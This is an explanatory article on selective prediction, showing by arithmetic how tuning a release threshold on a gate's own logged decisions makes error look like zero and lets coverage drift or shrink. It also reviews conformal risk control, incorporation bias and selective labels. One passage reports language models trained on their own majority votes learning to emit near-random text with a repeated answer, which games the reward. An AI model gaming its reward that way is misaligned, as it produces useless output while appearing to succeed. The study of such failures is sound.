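# Circular labels: tuning a release threshold on the system's own release decisions

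## What a gate does and what its log records

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every image, and an ordinary language model returns text for every prompt. A selective system scores each output and releases it only if the score is high enough. Otherwise the user sees "don't know", a referral to a person, or nothing. The older name for withholding outputs this way is the reject option, which *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces to work by Chow in 1957. The rule that releases or withholds outputs is the gate, and its score cut-off is the threshold.

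Teams eventually want to adjust a gate's release threshold. The gate's log is the easiest data to use, because the gate records its decisions automatically, while checking whether an output was correct usually takes expert time. But it is easy to mistake the log's record of which outputs were released for a record of which were correct. A team that does this tunes the threshold against the threshold's own past decisions. No literature seems to address this loop directly, so what is known about it comes from related work on selective prediction, diagnostic testing and online learning, and from elementary arithmetic.

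### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard definitions. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The function f produces the answer f(x) for an input x, and the function g decides on its release. With a score s(x) and a threshold t:

g(x) = 1 (release) if s(x) ≥ t, and g(x) = 0 (withhold) otherwise.

Two numbers describe how such a gate performs. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the gate releases, and selective risk is the share of released outputs that are wrong:

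coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over all inputs, and ℓ(x) is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. We can compute coverage from the gate's decisions alone, but selective risk also requires ℓ, which someone has to determine by checking answers.

Raising the threshold normally lowers both coverage, the share of answers released, and selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. A good score keeps the loss of coverage small for a given drop in risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that got about 6.5% of the validation images wrong when it answered every time. For a target selective risk of at most 1%, their procedure found a threshold that released answers for 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. With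 a target of 5%, the gate released answers for 96% of the images, and 4.9% of those were wrong.

A related quantity, the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong, often goes by a similar name. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls it joint risk and controls it with a gate for a system that translates English instructions into logical formulas for robots. Joint risk equals coverage times selective risk. If a gate releases 1% of outputs and all of those are wrong, its joint risk is only 1% but its selective risk is 100%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead sets its target on the outputs that the system releases, so its guarantee concerns selective risk.

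What counts as the best threshold depends on what the operator wants. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two standard problems: fix a ceiling on selective risk and release as much as possible under it, or fix a floor on coverage and make as few errors as possible above it. An operator can also put a price on each kind of result and maximise the total. In their 2017 paper Geifman and El-Yaniv grant that prices are useful where they exist, but doubt that most applications have meaningful ones. (What does it cost when an autopilot disengages?)

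### Calibrating a score is a different job from choosing a threshold

The score in these definitions only has to rank outputs, so a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being correct. Calibrating a score means transforming it so that, for example, about 90% of the outputs scored near 0.9 are correct. Choosing a threshold means picking the score at which release begins.

Calibrating a gate's scores with a strictly increasing transformation does not change the available combinations of coverage and risk, as Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. The transformation keeps the outputs in the same order, so the outputs above any cut-off on the new scale are the same ones that lay above some cut-off on the old scale, and vice versa. The gate can therefore release exactly the same sets of outputs as before.

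One of the eleven models in Shen's experiments shows how little can change. Gemma3-1B, a small open model, answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly while stating high confidence. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.687. A standard correction called Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, brought the gap down to 0.030. Yet a correct answer from this model outranked a wrong one only about 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and the correction left that figure alone. The score had become honest about the model's accuracy and was still nearly useless for sorting its answers. (Corrections that merge neighbouring scores can even do some harm. Isotonic regression, which fits a staircase, cut the number of distinct score levels in Shen's data from about 20 to about 5 on average, and a threshold cannot separate outputs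 that share a level.)

Calibration gives the score a scale that people can read. If release is worthwhile from an 80% chance of being correct, an operator with a calibrated score can set the threshold at 0.8. Without calibration, the right threshold differs from model to model. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied an assistant that follows a conversation and offers a hint of one to three words when its score reaches a threshold. Across six candidate models, the threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied by more than a factor of three. One model lost 28 points of F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when it ran at another model's threshold. The model that ranked moments best was also the worst calibrated, so good ranking is no evidence of good calibration, or the reverse.

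The terminology is confusing. The 2024 benchmark paper uses "coverage-calibration" to mean choosing a threshold that hits a target coverage, and other authors call a gate "calibrated" when they have set its threshold on labelled data, even if the score does not resemble a probability.

Both jobs need outputs labeled as correct or incorrect, and choosing a threshold can require many such labels. For each task, Shen used 200 questions with known answers to look for a threshold that kept selective risk under a budget with 95% confidence. At a budget of 20%, three of the 22 combinations of model and task had such a threshold. None did at 10%, although the best combination later got only 8.1% of its released test answers wrong.

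### LabourCrew, a gate for legal answers

Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, describe a current release gate for language-model output. Their system answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act of 2006. Language-model agents argue the worker's and the employer's side from retrieved passages of the statute, and each claim they make then receives a trust score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted sum with four parts:

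- the fraction of cited passages that exist in the retrieved evidence (weight 0.35)
- the fraction of quotations that match the statute word for word (0.25)
- how well the retrieval step rated the cited passages (0.20)
- the confidence that the arguing agent stated itself (0.20).

The gate accepts a claim if its trust score reaches the threshold τ. A separate program then rechecks every citation, and the system releases an opinion if at least one claim passes both checks. The trust score is a weighted sum, not a probability, so the gate is calibrated only in the sense that its threshold is set using labelled data.

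Faria and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, a method that turns results on n labelled cases into a bound on the expected error rate for later cases of the same kind. They take the smallest τ that satisfies

n/(n+1) · R̂(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where R̂(τ) is the rate of false acceptances among the labelled claims and α is the rate that the operator will tolerate, here 0.10. The added 1/(n+1) treats the next, unseen case as though it were an error. Wang and colleagues use the same formula with every labelled case in the denominator, and there the effect is easy to count: with 99 labelled cases and an α of 0.10, the threshold may let through at most nine errors.

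In the evaluation, the system accepted 87.6% of claims with a false-accept rate of 0.081, compared with 0.147 when a language model made the accept-or-reject decision directly. "False-accept rate" is ambiguous in the way described above. If it is the share of all claims that were wrongly accepted, as in the robot system, the selective risk was about 9.2% (0.081 divided by 0.876). If it is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, the selective risk was 8.1%.

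For tuning, the source of the labels behind R̂ matters most. Faria and colleagues ran the agents over questions they had set aside, logged the trust score of each candidate claim, and had a reviewer with legal training mark each claim as faithful or unfaithful to the law. The reviewer read and judged every claim, whatever its score, so the gate's own decision did not affect the labels.

These labels still have limits. Faria and colleagues point out that a claim can be well cited and substantively wrong, and they assume without testing it that the calibration questions resemble those the system will receive in use. Wang and colleagues instead label each translation by comparing it with a reference formula. Talukder and Haque had to use a language model to judge when a hint would help, and they say that such labels do not show when a person needed one.

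### Four things a log may hold

In daily operation, nobody reads every output the way the legal reviewer did. The gate keeps a log instead, and each entry contains up to four different facts about an output.

The score is a number that the system computes before release. The gate's decision to release or withhold follows from the score and the threshold, so it adds no information if both are known. The log contains a human decision only if a person reviewed the case and acted on it, for instance by releasing an output that the gate had withheld. The outcome is whether the output was correct. It is determined later by some kind of check, and for many outputs it is never determined.

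Many logs could compress all this into one field with a name like "approved". Five invented entries show what such a field would lose.

| Output | Score | Gate's decision | Human decision | Outcome | "Approved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | released | none | never checked | yes |
| B | high | released | none | wrong | yes |
| C | high | released | withdrew it | wrong | no |
| D | middling | withheld | released it | correct | yes |
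| E | middling | withheld | none | never checked | no |

Outputs A, B and D all carry a "yes", but B was wrong, D was correct, and nobody knows whether A was correct. C carries a "no" because a person caught an error, and E carries one only because its score was below the threshold. Once the four facts are combined in one field, nobody can recover them from it, and an analyst who takes "approved" as the correct answer will use the gate's decision as a label for most of the log.

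Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, kept such facts apart when they tested a system that answers business questions from a company's data. They stored a trace of each run: queries, results, errors and the final answer. Separately they kept reference answers written by people who knew the business area. Each automatic check could return "yes", "partial", "no" or "unknown", and they left the unknowns out of the pass rate and reported how many runs had a verdict at all. (They call that share coverage too, which has nothing to do with the share of outputs released.)

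The more capable of two configurations delivered a complete and plausible answer in all 30 runs of finance questions. The traces showed that it had used the wrong source table in 15 runs and skipped a required step of the analysis in 27. A log with one field for "answered" would have recorded all 30 runs as successes. Kolli and colleagues advise against using thresholds on their scores as release gates until experts have reviewed them.

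### A running example

In a made-up example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, divided by score into five bands of 2,000. From the lowest band to the highest, 50, 70, 85, 95 and 99% of the outputs are correct. The operator does not know these rates.

A correct release gains 1 point, a wrong release loses 4, and withholding scores 0. If an output has a chance p of being correct, releasing it scores p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same kind of scoring for tests of language models, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. When t is 0.8, the penalty is 4 points.

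| Bands released | Coverage | Wrong releases | Selective risk | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 20 | 1.0% | 1,900 |
| 99 and 95% | 40% | 120 | 3.0% | 3,400 |
| 99, 95 and 85% | 60% | 420 | 7.0% | 3,900 |
| 99, 95, 85 and 70% | 80% | 1,020 | 12.75% | 2,900 |
| all five | 100% | 2,020 | 20.2% | −100 |

The gate currently releases the top two bands, with 40% coverage, 3.0% selective risk, and 1.2% joint risk. The score is fairly good. According to a formula from Wang and colleagues, a gate using a score with no information could release only about 6% of the outputs at that joint risk, and a gate using a perfect score could release 81%.

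The best rule under these payoffs releases three bands. The 85% band contains 1,700 correct outputs and 300 wrong ones, so releasing it would add 1,700 − 1,200 = 500 points. The next band down would lose 1,000, even though the selective risk of all four bands together, 12.75%, is comfortably below the 20% at which a single release breaks even. The average over everything released can look fine while the last band added loses points, so the operator needs to know the correct rate near the threshold. (An operator with a fixed ceiling of 5% on selective risk would have no reason to move, since three bands already give 7%.)

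The threshold is therefore one band too high, and the evidence for lowering it lies in the 2,000 outputs in the 85% band, all of which the gate has withheld. Unless someone has intervened, the log contains a score and the decision "withheld" for each output, but no outcome.

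## Tuning a threshold on the gate's own decisions

The quickest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to copy the gate's decisions into the label column, so that a released output counts as correct and a withheld one as incorrect. These are called decision labels, and any standard tuning procedure will run on them.

The results of those procedures follow from the definitions by simple arithmetic. The calculations below ignore human overrides. They assume that each round of tuning uses a fresh batch of 10,000 outputs with the same mix of scores and the same correct rates, and that outputs in the same band are equally likely to be correct whatever their scores.

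### Measured error is zero at the old threshold

Let t₀ be the threshold that the gate used while it filled the log, and let c(t) be the coverage at a threshold t. The decision label of an output is 1 if its score is at least t₀, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the analyst tries out some other threshold t on this log. The new threshold disagrees with the label only for outputs whose scores lie between t and t₀. It follows that:

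measured error = |c(t) − c(t₀)|

measured precision = c(t₀)/c(t) if t is below t₀, and 1 otherwise

measured recall = c(t)/c(t₀) if t is above t₀, and 1 otherwise

Precision is the share of released outputs labelled "correct", so true precision is 1 minus selective risk. Recall is the share of outputs labelled "correct" that the gate releases. All three formulas contain only coverage, so they don't depend on whether any output was actually right or wrong. At t₀, the measured error is 0 and measured precision and recall are both 100%.

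In the running example, the gate actually releases 120 wrong outputs and withholds 4,100 correct ones, so 42.2% of its decisions are wrong.

Decision labels also make the ranking look perfect. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Its true value in the running example is about 0.81. With decision labels it is exactly 1, because every output labelled "correct" scored above t₀ and every other output scored below. The measured AUROC would still be 1 if the system drew its scores at random, which would give a true AUROC of 0.5.

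Calibrating on these labels is also harmful. Isotonic regression would fit a single step, assigning a probability of 0 to everything below t₀ and 1 to everything above it. The 85% band would get a 0, so the score would no longer distinguish it from the 50% band. An operator who then set the threshold at 0.8 on this "calibrated" scale would reproduce the old gate's decisions.

### The tuning rule alone decides where the threshold goes

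A team that minimises measured error will keep its old threshold or choose one that makes the same decisions on the log, since only these have an error of zero. Any threshold between the highest withheld score and the lowest released score qualifies, so the software has to pick one. If it always picks the lowest released score, coverage shrinks by about one output in 10,000 per round, which nobody would notice.

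Maximising F1 or the operator's points also leaves the threshold in place. With decision labels, the current gate in the running example appears to earn 4,000 points, against a true 3,400. Releasing the 85% band as well would appear to lower the total to −4,000, because all 2,000 outputs in that band are labelled "incorrect" and each would subtract 4 points. It would actually raise the total to 3,900, so an operator who relied on the log would reject the one change they ought to make.

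Rules with a tolerance behave differently. Suppose the team wants the lowest threshold at which precision is at least 95%. With true labels this is a sensible rule: it would lower the threshold until coverage reached 48%, where exactly 5% of released outputs are wrong, and it would give the same answer in every later round. With decision labels, precision is c(t₀)/c(t), so the rule picks the threshold at which

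c(t) = c(t₀)/0.95

The gate now releases about 5% more outputs. These additional outputs are labeled "correct" in the next log, so the rule allows another 5%. After k rounds, coverage is c₀/0.95ᵏ, where c₀ is the starting coverage, until it reaches 100%. Starting from 40%, that takes 18 rounds.

| Round | Coverage | Precision measured when tuning | True selective risk | True total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
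| start | 40.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 3,400 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 95% | 3.6% | 3,453 |
| 5 | 51.7% | 95% | 5.7% | 3,692 |
| 8 | 60.3% | 95% | 7.1% | 3,885 |
| 10 | 66.8% | 95% | 9.3% | 3,560 |
| 15 | 86.3% | 95% | 15.5% | 1,949 |
| 18 | 100% | 95.7% | 20.2% | −100 |

By the fourth round, more than 5% of released outputs are wrong, which the rule was meant to prevent. Around the eighth round, the threshold passes very close to its best position under the operator's payoffs, but it keeps moving because nothing in the log identifies that position. A team that retunes every month would be releasing everything after a year and a half, and the precision computed from its log would never have fallen below 95%. A stricter target only slows this down; at 99%, it takes 92 rounds to reach the point where everything is released.

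A team worried about losing good outputs might instead choose the highest threshold with a measured recall of at least 95%. Measured recall is c(t)/c(t₀), so coverage shrinks by 5% each round, from 40% to 15.9% after 18 rounds. Selective risk falls from 3.0% to 1.0%, so spot checks of released outputs would show an improvement. But the total drops from 3,400 points to about 1,510, and the share of all correct outputs that the gate releases falls from 48.6% to 19.7%, even though measured recall is 95% in every round.

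Statistical guarantees do not help if the labels are circular. Faria and colleagues set the threshold in LabourCrew using a conformal rule with a tolerance of 0.10. They used a reviewer's judgments as labels, so their threshold does not have this problem. If the rule used decision labels instead, with the false-accept rate taken as a share of all outputs, it would add almost ten percentage points of coverage each round and take the gate from 40% to just under 100% in six rounds. The guarantee would remain valid, but it would only limit how often the new gate releases something that the old gate would have withheld.

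The pace of the drift also depends on which logs the team keeps. If it applies the 95% precision rule to all past logs pooled together, the older decisions slow the drift, and coverage is only about 51% after 50 rounds, though still rising. If it always uses the first gate's decisions as labels, the threshold moves once, coverage reaches 42.1%, and both stay there. So the threshold keeps drifting only if the team keeps updating the labels from the gate's latest decisions.

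### Gates with several checks

Many gates, like LabourCrew's, combine several checks, so no single check determines the decision label. An analyst who compares one check with the labels will find an accuracy below 100% and a plot that looks like ordinary noisy data. The comparison is still circular, because each check is scored on its agreement with a decision it helped to make.

Suppose a gate releases an output if at least two of its three checks pass it, but the checks are worthless, and each passes or fails an output on the toss of a fair coin. Each check is right half the time when scored against the truth, but three quarters of the time when scored against the gate's decisions, because it disagrees with the gate only when both other checks disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time.

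Suppose the team is offered a perfect check, which passes exactly the correct outputs. The gate's decisions are random and the new check is not yet part of the gate, so the check agrees with those decisions only half the time. A team that selected checks by measured accuracy would keep the three coins at 75% and reject the perfect check at 50%.

If a gate releases an output only when every check passes it, each check will have a measured recall of 100%. No check will appear to have blocked a correct output, because any output it blocked is labeled "incorrect".

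Weighted scores have the same problem. If four independent part-scores with equal spread receive the LabourCrew weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, their correlations with the total are 0.68, 0.49, 0.39 and 0.39, which are proportional to the weights. A team that fitted new weights to the gate's decisions would roughly recover the old ones, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the old weights were well chosen.

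A gate with many inputs need not be circular if its labels come from elsewhere. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, built a gate to select training examples for a small language model. Its 16 inputs included a verifier's result, the agreement among three larger models and those models' stated confidence. Feng fitted it to 3,177 model responses on 353 examples, each response labeled for whether it was well formed and reached the same decision as human adjudicators. Agreement among the models therefore counted only as far as it predicted the human decision. On held-out responses, the gate's AUROC was 0.91, though some closely related examples fell on both sides of the split.

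Sound labels for the gate did not guarantee a sound model trained on its selection. Most of the examples that Feng then filtered had no human labels. The small model trained on a weighted version of the selection was 16.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained on unfiltered responses, but in three training runs it never correctly identified a refuted claim. In two runs it answered "not enough information" to all 167 test claims.

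### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers have long called this kind of circularity incorporation bias. It arises when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, the finding that a study treats as the truth. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that it makes a test look better on both usual measures, sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test clears). It often occurs when the reference is a doctor's judgment, because the doctor has usually seen the test result.

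Their example is a study by Mater and colleagues of how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a failing shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from around the brain. As their reference, the researchers used the neurosurgeons' decision to operate on the shunt, which the surgeons made after looking at the images. A scan that looked bad made an operation more likely, and the operation then counted as proof that the scan was right. If a failing shunt looked normal on the scan and the surgeons left it alone, the study would count that scan as correct too.

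Pavlou and colleagues still consider the choice reasonable, because no independent reference existed, and they report that Mater's team itself warned that the sensitivity might be too high. The surgeons presumably also considered symptoms, so the reference depended only partly on the images. A release gate's decision labels depend entirely on the gate's score, so the bias is as large as it can be.

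A reference can also look independent when the argument that depends on it is circular. In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, Kane (2013) examined three studies that American courts hear as evidence that trained police officers can recognise drug-impaired drivers. He used QUADAS, a checklist of 14 questions about studies of diagnostic tests, and answered "no" for all three studies to the question of whether the reference was independent of the test.

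In two of them, a laboratory had tested the drivers' blood or urine. Such a test detects a drug in the body, but traces can remain long after the effects have worn off. To infer impairment, the studies argued that an officer could hardly have named the right drug unless the driver had been impaired by it. That assumes the officers' examination works, which is what the studies set out to test.

Some predictions may also have been right because the driver had already admitted taking something. One study recorded 682 drug predictions and 434 confessions, so up to 64% of the predictions may have followed a confession. Kane's verdicts are only one critic's. He also found several other faults in the same studies, so nobody can tell how much of the reported accuracy is due to the circular argument.

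### Models trained on their own majority votes

Retuning a threshold changes which outputs a gate releases, but not the outputs themselves. Training a language model on its own verdicts can also change its answers, so the loop can do more harm. Several groups ran this experiment in 2025 and 2026. They usually had the model answer each question many times, used the most common answer as the label, and rewarded every answer that matched it. The label records the answer the model already tends to give, much as a decision label records what the gate already did.

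In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mid-sized open model for mathematics, this way. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. They ran the training on three collections of problems, compared it with training on the true answers, and tested both on competition problems that the models had not trained on.

At first the self-made labels worked surprisingly well. The model roughly doubled its starting accuracy on all three collections, and on two of them its peak accuracy was about the same as that of the model trained on true answers. On the largest and hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to produce near-random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem, which maximizes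 a reward based only on agreement among its own answers. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), another majority-vote experiment, the model sometimes reasoned correctly but then gave "0" as its answer.

Two of the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tried are directly relevant to gates. In the first, they took the labels from the original model and did not update them. Training stayed stable, and the results were about as good as those the loop had reached. This matches the arithmetic for a gate that keeps its first set of labels, where the threshold moves once and stops. In the second, they held back 1% of the problems, about 170, with their true answers. Accuracy on that set was enough to show when to stop training.

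The loop helps at first, despite its circular labels, because a majority vote can add information when the model is right more often than not. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works this out for questions with two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 if each attempt is right more than half the time, and 0 if it is right less than half the time. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 88% of cases with 33 votes and about 98% with 101. The votes alone don't show which kind of question the model is answering, so some outside check is needed.

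Their experiments are consistent with this. With ordinary majority-vote training, a model with 7 billion parameters improved on all six test sets. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on a set of standard mathematics problems, but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on another set. On a set of hard competition problems, the smaller model collapsed, with hardly any of its labels correct at any stage even as the share of its attempts that agreed with one another climbed towards 100%. Wang and colleagues designed a more cautious training method, with which the smaller model reached 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%, but it still collapsed on the competition problems.

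Once a model has settled on an answer, more of the same training does not change it. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions with ten options and called a question decided when one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its winner. Small differences at the start and the luck of the first few votes largely determined which option won. Similarly, a gate whose team minimises measured error keeps whatever threshold it began with.

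Researchers disagree about how far to trust this kind of training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) defends it up to a point, arguing that the outcome depends on whether the label errors have a shared component. Wrong votes that pull in different directions on different questions can largely cancel out over a batch. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) is more discouraging. Of the models tested with self-made rewards, only a model specialised in mathematics held up under prolonged training with majority votes. Shared errors are a problem for gates because decision labels mark every correct output below the threshold as incorrect and every wrong output above it as correct. On each side of the threshold, all the errors therefore point in the same direction.

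### Choosing and reporting a threshold on the same true labels

Choosing a threshold on true labels and then reporting the gate's performance on the same cases is a milder fault that is easy to confuse with circular labels. The reported performance will tend to be too good, because the threshold was fitted partly to chance features of that sample. Pavlou and colleagues warn radiologists about this, especially in small studies. Because true labels contain information about correctness, the overestimate shrinks as the sample grows, and testing on a fresh sample reveals it. With decision labels, enlarging the log from 10,000 outputs to ten million does not make the result any less misleading.

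*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to handle the milder fault. The system it describes reads drawings of molecules in scientific papers and converts them into machine-readable notation. Four recognition programs read each drawing, and the gate releases a structure only if enough of them agree. Guan and colleagues tested the possible rules on 263 chemistry-journal drawings whose true structures they knew.

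The strict rule, which requires three of the four programs to agree, released 137 structures, 135 of them correct, for a precision of 0.985. The looser rule, which requires two of the four to agree, released 215, 191 of them correct, for a precision of 0.888. Because Guan and colleagues had selected both rules on the same 263 drawings, they also calculated lower bounds that allow for the selection, which were 0.940 for the strict rule and 0.829 for the looser one. They say users should hold the gate to these bounds.

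Most of the gap between 0.985 and 0.940 comes from the small sample. If the strict rule had been fixed before anyone saw the data, an ordinary 95% lower bound on 135 out of 137 would have been about 0.955. The remaining drop to 0.940 comes from having considered several rules.

They also ran the system on a large archive of open-access papers and gave a fresh sample of 400 released structures to a chemist who did not know how many programs had agreed on each. Of the structures the chemist could judge, 99.5% were correct where at least three programs had agreed, and 95.8% where exactly two had. On the original drawings, only 71.8% had been correct where exactly two agreed, so the two collections clearly differ in difficulty. The chemist's figures are therefore good evidence about the archive, but they cannot show how much the original numbers overstated accuracy.

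One of their side experiments relates to the majority-vote results. They had three of the programs each read a drawing, redraw the structure from that reading, and read the new drawing. DECIMER arrived at the same structure 92.2% of the time, more often than either of the others, but only 41.1% of its repeated readings were correct.

Guan and colleagues suggest that the released structures could help train future recognition programs. If such a program later joined the gate, it would agree with the older programs partly because it had been trained on structures they had voted for. The number of agreeing programs would then be weaker evidence that a structure is correct than it was on the 263 drawings.

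## Outcomes that are seen only for released outputs

The obvious repair is to replace decision labels with later evidence of whether each output was correct, such as a user complaint or a failed test, but this evidence exists only for released outputs. Even if every released output gets an accurate outcome label, nobody uses the withheld outputs, so nobody learns whether they were correct.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it

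In the running example, the gate releases the 99% and 95% bands. The outcome labels show 3,880 correct releases and 120 wrong ones, so the operator knows the true selective risk (3.0%) and the true total (3,400 points). The operator can also calculate exactly how a stricter gate would have done, because everything it would have released is already labelled. Releasing only the top band would have earned 1,900 points, so raising the threshold would be a mistake.

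A more lenient gate would release outputs that have no labels. As far as the operator knows, anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 outputs in the next band could be correct.

| Bands released | Selective risk, from the labels | Total points, from the labels | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0% | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 99 and 95% (current) | 3.0% | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 99, 95 and 85% | 2.0% to 35.3% | −4,600 to 5,400 | 3,900 |
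| 99, 95, 85 and 70% | 1.5% to 51.5% | −12,600 to 7,400 | 2,900 |
| all five | 1.2% to 61.2% | −20,600 to 9,400 | −100 |

The range for three bands runs from a heavy loss to well above what the gate earns now, so the labels don't show whether the change would be an improvement. Recall could also be anywhere between 39% and 100%, because the gate releases 3,880 correct outputs and anywhere from none to all of the 6,000 withheld outputs could be correct.

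A team that counts withheld outputs as wrong is using the lowest value in every range. It will reject the third band, as it did with decision labels. The rule that requires 95% precision does stop drifting. Precision at the current threshold is 97%, so the team could lower the threshold, but it cannot tell from the labels how far.

A gate that is too lenient is much easier to correct than one that is too strict, because an over-strict gate withholds the outputs that would show it to be over-strict. If a lenient gate released four bands, the labels would show that the lowest contained 1,400 correct outputs and 600 wrong ones, a net loss of 1,000 points. The operator would then raise the threshold by one band and arrive at the best rule.

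### Selective labels

Researchers call labels selective when the outcome is known only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. Let X be the recorded facts about a case and Y its outcome, and let O be 1 if the decision reveals the outcome and 0 if it hides it. The data contain X and O for every case, but Y only where O = 1. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) says that evaluation data "were collected under the very decision system we seek to improve".

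Bail is the standard example. Judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, point out that the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. That prediction can be checked only for defendants who are released. *The Selective Labels Problem* explains that this complicates comparing an algorithm with the judges, because the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Similarly, a bank sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan.

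De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. A call worker decides whether to investigate each report. If the worker chooses to investigate, the data include whether the child was placed outside the home within the next 730 days. If the worker screens the call out, that outcome is missing. The data covered 83,311 referrals for 47,305 children, with more than 800 variables per referral.

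As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, a model trained on such data estimates P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1), the chance of the outcome given the recorded facts among cases that a human had already picked out, rather than P(Y = 1 | X), the same chance among all cases. The two can differ even for people with identical records. For example, a judge may notice something in the courtroom that no database contains, so the released defendants are safer than the detained ones with the same record.

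An automatic gate uses no such private information, only the score, which is in the log. Within the released bands the two quantities are therefore equal, and the measured rates of 99% and 95% can be trusted. Below the threshold, the second quantity is undefined because no case there has O = 1.

Any figure for the withheld bands is therefore an extrapolation. A straight line through the two measured rates predicts 91% for the next band, then 87% and 83%. All three exceed the break-even rate of 80%, so a team that believed the line would release everything and end up at −100 points. A logistic curve, which is a straight line in log-odds, fits the two measured rates equally well and predicts about 78% for the next band. A team that believed the curve would leave the gate unchanged, even though the next band's true rate is 85%, which is above break-even.

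An answer withheld by a gate usually still exists, so an expert could be paid to review it later. A random audit of withheld outputs would therefore supply some of the missing labels. A bank can't do the same for refused loans, because the borrower never got the money and there is no repayment to observe.

### Why reweighting fails under a fixed threshold

Inverse probability weighting is a standard statistical remedy for unrepresentative samples. It gives each observed case a weight of 1/P(O = 1 | X), so a case with a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts as ten. Suppose the gate released a random tenth of the 85% band. About 200 outputs would get labels, and about 170 of them would be correct. Weighting each output by 10 would give the right estimate, about 1,700 correct outputs out of 2,000.

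The method requires that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the decision is unrelated to the outcome. It also requires that every case had some chance of being observed, a condition called positivity. The first condition is a constant concern with human decision-makers, but an automatic gate meets it trivially because cases with the same score all get the same decision.

The same fact violates positivity. Every output below the threshold had zero probability of being released, and no weight can make up for cases that never appear. Every released output had a probability of one, so it gets a weight of 1, and weighting leaves the data unchanged. More traffic would not help either, because even a million further outputs would add no labels to the 85% band.

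De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity is rarely reasonable even for human decisions, because people's decisions leave unobserved the outcomes of the cases they find easy. They give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so nobody can learn from data how such defendants behave when released. They propose trusting the experts where the experts agree. They first train a model to predict the human decision. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they record the call worker's judgment as the outcome. They reweight the remaining cases.

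On the real hotline data this made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few calls were so clear-cut. Another experiment used a partly artificial version of the data in which confident rejections were common and always right. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those rejections, and a test on observed outcomes alone did not reveal the problem.

The remedy assumes that people agree because they know something. A gate is perfectly consistent below its threshold only because it applies a rule. Applying the method to a gate would mark every withheld output as incorrect, which would reproduce the decision labels.

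### When the team retunes again and again

The asymmetry between strict and lenient gates gets worse over time if the samples are small. Suppose the gate has the best threshold and releases three bands. Each month the team checks 20 released outputs from the lowest band and closes the band if fewer than 16 are correct, that is, if the measured rate falls below break-even. The true rate is 85%, yet chance alone will produce such a result in about 17% of months. The probability that the team wrongly closes the band within a year is about 89%. After that, it never collects another outcome from the band, so no run of good luck can reopen it. (Pooling the months would make the mistake rarer, but just as permanent.)

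*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for the simplest form of this situation. Cases arrive one at a time and are indistinguishable, like the outputs of a single band, and the decision-maker does not know their success rate. An accepted case earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails. A rejected case earns nothing, and its outcome is not observed. Wei's numerical example uses c = 0.8, which gives the payoffs of the running example divided by five.

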